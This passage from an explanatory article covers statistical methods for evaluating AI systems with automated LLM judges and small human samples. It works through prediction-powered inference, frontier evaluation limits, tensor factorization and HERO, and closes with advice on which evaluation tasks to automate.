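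A developer without human votes might use a second judge to confirm the first one's results. Luna found a significant winner in 14 of those 23 pairs and was right in seven. When Han and Kim kept only the results that Haiku confirmed, seven of the remaining eight were right, but the other 15 pairs had no result. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite brought no improvement, because both were wrong about the same pair. Without human votes, a developer can't tell whether a second judge is removing errors or repeating them.

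In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) improved automated judges' agreement with people and with one another by giving them more detailed guidelines. They had a language model generate several explanations for each human rating, kept only those that led to the rating the person had given, and distilled these into the guidelines. If the original ratings are biased, though, the guidelines may pass on that bias.

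### Correcting a judge with a human sample

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most developers either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or make rough corrections, such as combining several prompts. A better method is to have the judge score a large number of outputs and use a small human sample to measure its error. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimated average human score is

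$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - f_i)$$

Here $f$ is a judge's score and $h$ is a human score. The first term averages the judge's scores for $N$ outputs. The second term is the average difference between the human and judge scores on $n$ other outputs.

Suppose the judge gives 40,000 chatbot answers an average score of 3.9. On another 400 answers, people give an average score of 3.5 and the judge gives 3.8, so the judge scores 0.3 points too high. Subtracting that from 3.9 gives a corrected estimate of 3.6.

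To see what the judge adds, suppose that human scores and judge scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's errors (the differences between the two scores for the same answer) have a standard deviation of 0.6. The 400 human scores alone would give a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.050. With the judge, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{40{,}000} + \frac{0.6^2}{400}} \approx 0.030$$

Matching this precision without the judge would take about 1,080 human labels. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 differences, so running the judge on four million answers would raise that number of labels only to about 1,110.

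A constant bias does no harm here, because the correction removes it. A judge that scores every answer 0.3 too high is as useful as one with no bias. Errors that vary from one answer to the next do reduce the savings. The table changes only the size of these errors.

| Standard deviation of judge errors | Correlation between judge and human scores | Equivalent number of human labels | Equivalent number with the best weight |
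|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 4,000 | 4,120 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 1,080 | 1,200 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 615 | 740 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 396 | 530 |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | 276 | 430 |

When the judge's errors are 1.0 or more, the simple method does worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the 400 human scores. An analyst can avoid this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, as in the last column. A poor judge then does little harm, but it doesn't greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. If the essay judges' correlations of about 0.5 are typical of a task, 400 human labels with a judge would give as precise an estimate as about 530 without one.

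Noise in the human labels also counts as judge error. If raters' scores correlate 0.6 with their own earlier scores, as in the example above, even a perfect judge could make a set of human labels at most as informative as a set 2.5 times as large.

The method requires a random human sample. If people check only the answers that the judge marked as bad, they will find where it was too harsh but not where it was too generous, and the correction will be wrong for the other answers. It also requires sound human labels, because it estimates what those raters would have said about every output. If crowd workers miss most factual errors, the method will give a precise estimate of how many errors they would notice. The standard errors above also assume that the 400 labels are independent.

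The correction also adjusts only the average, not individual scores. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to remove each judge's average bias, the judges' typical error fell only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge had failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, still far too many errors for a school to rely on it.

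### A limit for the newest models

The strongest AI systems are the hardest to judge, because no better model is available to check them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this kind of correction can save at most half of the human labels. It saved even less in their experiments.

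For example, suppose a model and its judge each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The judge marks an answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Its marks would have a correlation of only 0.51 with the truth, and even an unlimited number of them would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 26%. If the judge were the same model and always gave the same answers, it would mark everything correct, and just as many human labels would be needed as without it.

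The worked example with 400 labels saves 63%. In a test with right and wrong answers, saving that much would require a judge more accurate than the model. But judging can be easier than answering. A judge with a reliable answer key, or a program that checks each step, may be much more accurate than the model even if it could not have answered the questions itself.

### Learning from other models and earlier tests

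Two methods from 2026 get more out of a few human labels by using data that an ordinary evaluation ignores.

Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, combine scores for many models and prompts. Their method, tensor factorization, assumes that a few hidden factors explain how raters score a model on a prompt. For image generators, these might include drawing legible text or the right number of objects. The quality of model $m$ on prompt $p$, as rater $r$ sees it, is

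$$q_{mpr} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{mk}\,d_{pk}\,w_{rk}$$

For each factor $k$, $s$ is the model's strength, $d$ is how much the prompt depends on that factor, and $w$ is how much weight the rater gives it. A computer first estimates the models' strengths and the prompts' demands from many judge scores. It then holds these fixed and uses the human labels only to estimate the weights people give to the factors and their cutoffs between grades. The researchers used ten factors, so few values have to be estimated from human labels.

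They tested this on about 18,000 human comparisons of images from four generators. Using only 10% of the comparisons, fewer than two per prompt, they could tell some of the generators apart on particular kinds of prompt. The method also predicted the average scores of models that no person had rated. However, more labels still separated the models better, and the method needs judges whose scores contain some information about human preferences. Several judges with the same bias would be of little use, so they recommend adding judges with different criteria.

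The other method, *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses earlier tests. It is for a company that has many cheap ratings and a few expert ones from past rounds, but no expert ratings for its newest model. The cheap ratings can come from people or LLM judges. HERO uses the past expert ratings to estimate how often each rater catches a real defect and how often they correctly pass a sound output. A report of a defect then counts for more if it comes from a rater who rarely raises false alarms.

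The following results come from a test on generated 3D objects. Experts had checked 10% of the earlier material. Judging from the published errors, about 24% of the objects were defective.

| Method | Estimated share of defective objects | Standard deviation | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the cheap raters | 11.0% | 1.9 points | 13.1 points |
| HERO, step 1: adjust for each rater's reliability | 30.2% | 7.0 points | 9.3 points |
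| HERO, step 2: also use shared information | 28.8% | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |

The majority vote was precise but missed more than half of the defects. Adjusting for reliability removed much of this bias but made the estimate less stable. The second step compares information about the new outputs with the same information from earlier rounds and corrects for chance differences. In this test, the information was GPT-5's prediction of whether each object was defective. In both case studies, the second step reduced the estimate's standard deviation by about 5% to 10%, as much as collecting roughly 11% to 23% more ratings would.

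HERO assumes that raters are as reliable now as they were in earlier rounds, and that the old and new material is comparable. Neither is certain, since human raters can change over time and automated judges can change with each version.

### Which tasks to hand over

Evaluators should check answers with a program when they can. Maia Polo and colleagues advise against using their own method for code that comes with a test suite, because running the tests shows whether the code works.

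For matters of taste, an automated judge can do much of the early evaluation. Arena has trained a model on millions of its visitors' votes and uses it to rank new systems in under an hour. In a test on systems released after the training data ended, the model's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. It identified the higher-rated of two systems more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 rating points apart. That is accurate enough to pick the most promising of 20 new versions. Arena labels these scores as automatic and updates them when enough human votes arrive. It has to keep collecting votes to train the model because people's preferences change.

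People are still needed when two systems are close, because a small bias in the automated judge can then decide the winner. A developer also needs a human check before using a judge on a new language or kind of task, or before comparing its own models with a rival's if the judge comes from the same company. To correct an average score, it is enough for people to score a random sample of outputs. But a qualified person should check every answer that somebody will act on, such as an answer about a drug in a hospital, because a corrected average doesn't show whether a particular answer is safe. When the question is whether outputs are offensive, the raters have to include enough of the people who might be offended.

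After a team hands work over to an automated judge, it can use reference items to detect changes in the judge, as it would with human raters. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. The smallest change, of 19 points in 1,000, took about 100 essays.
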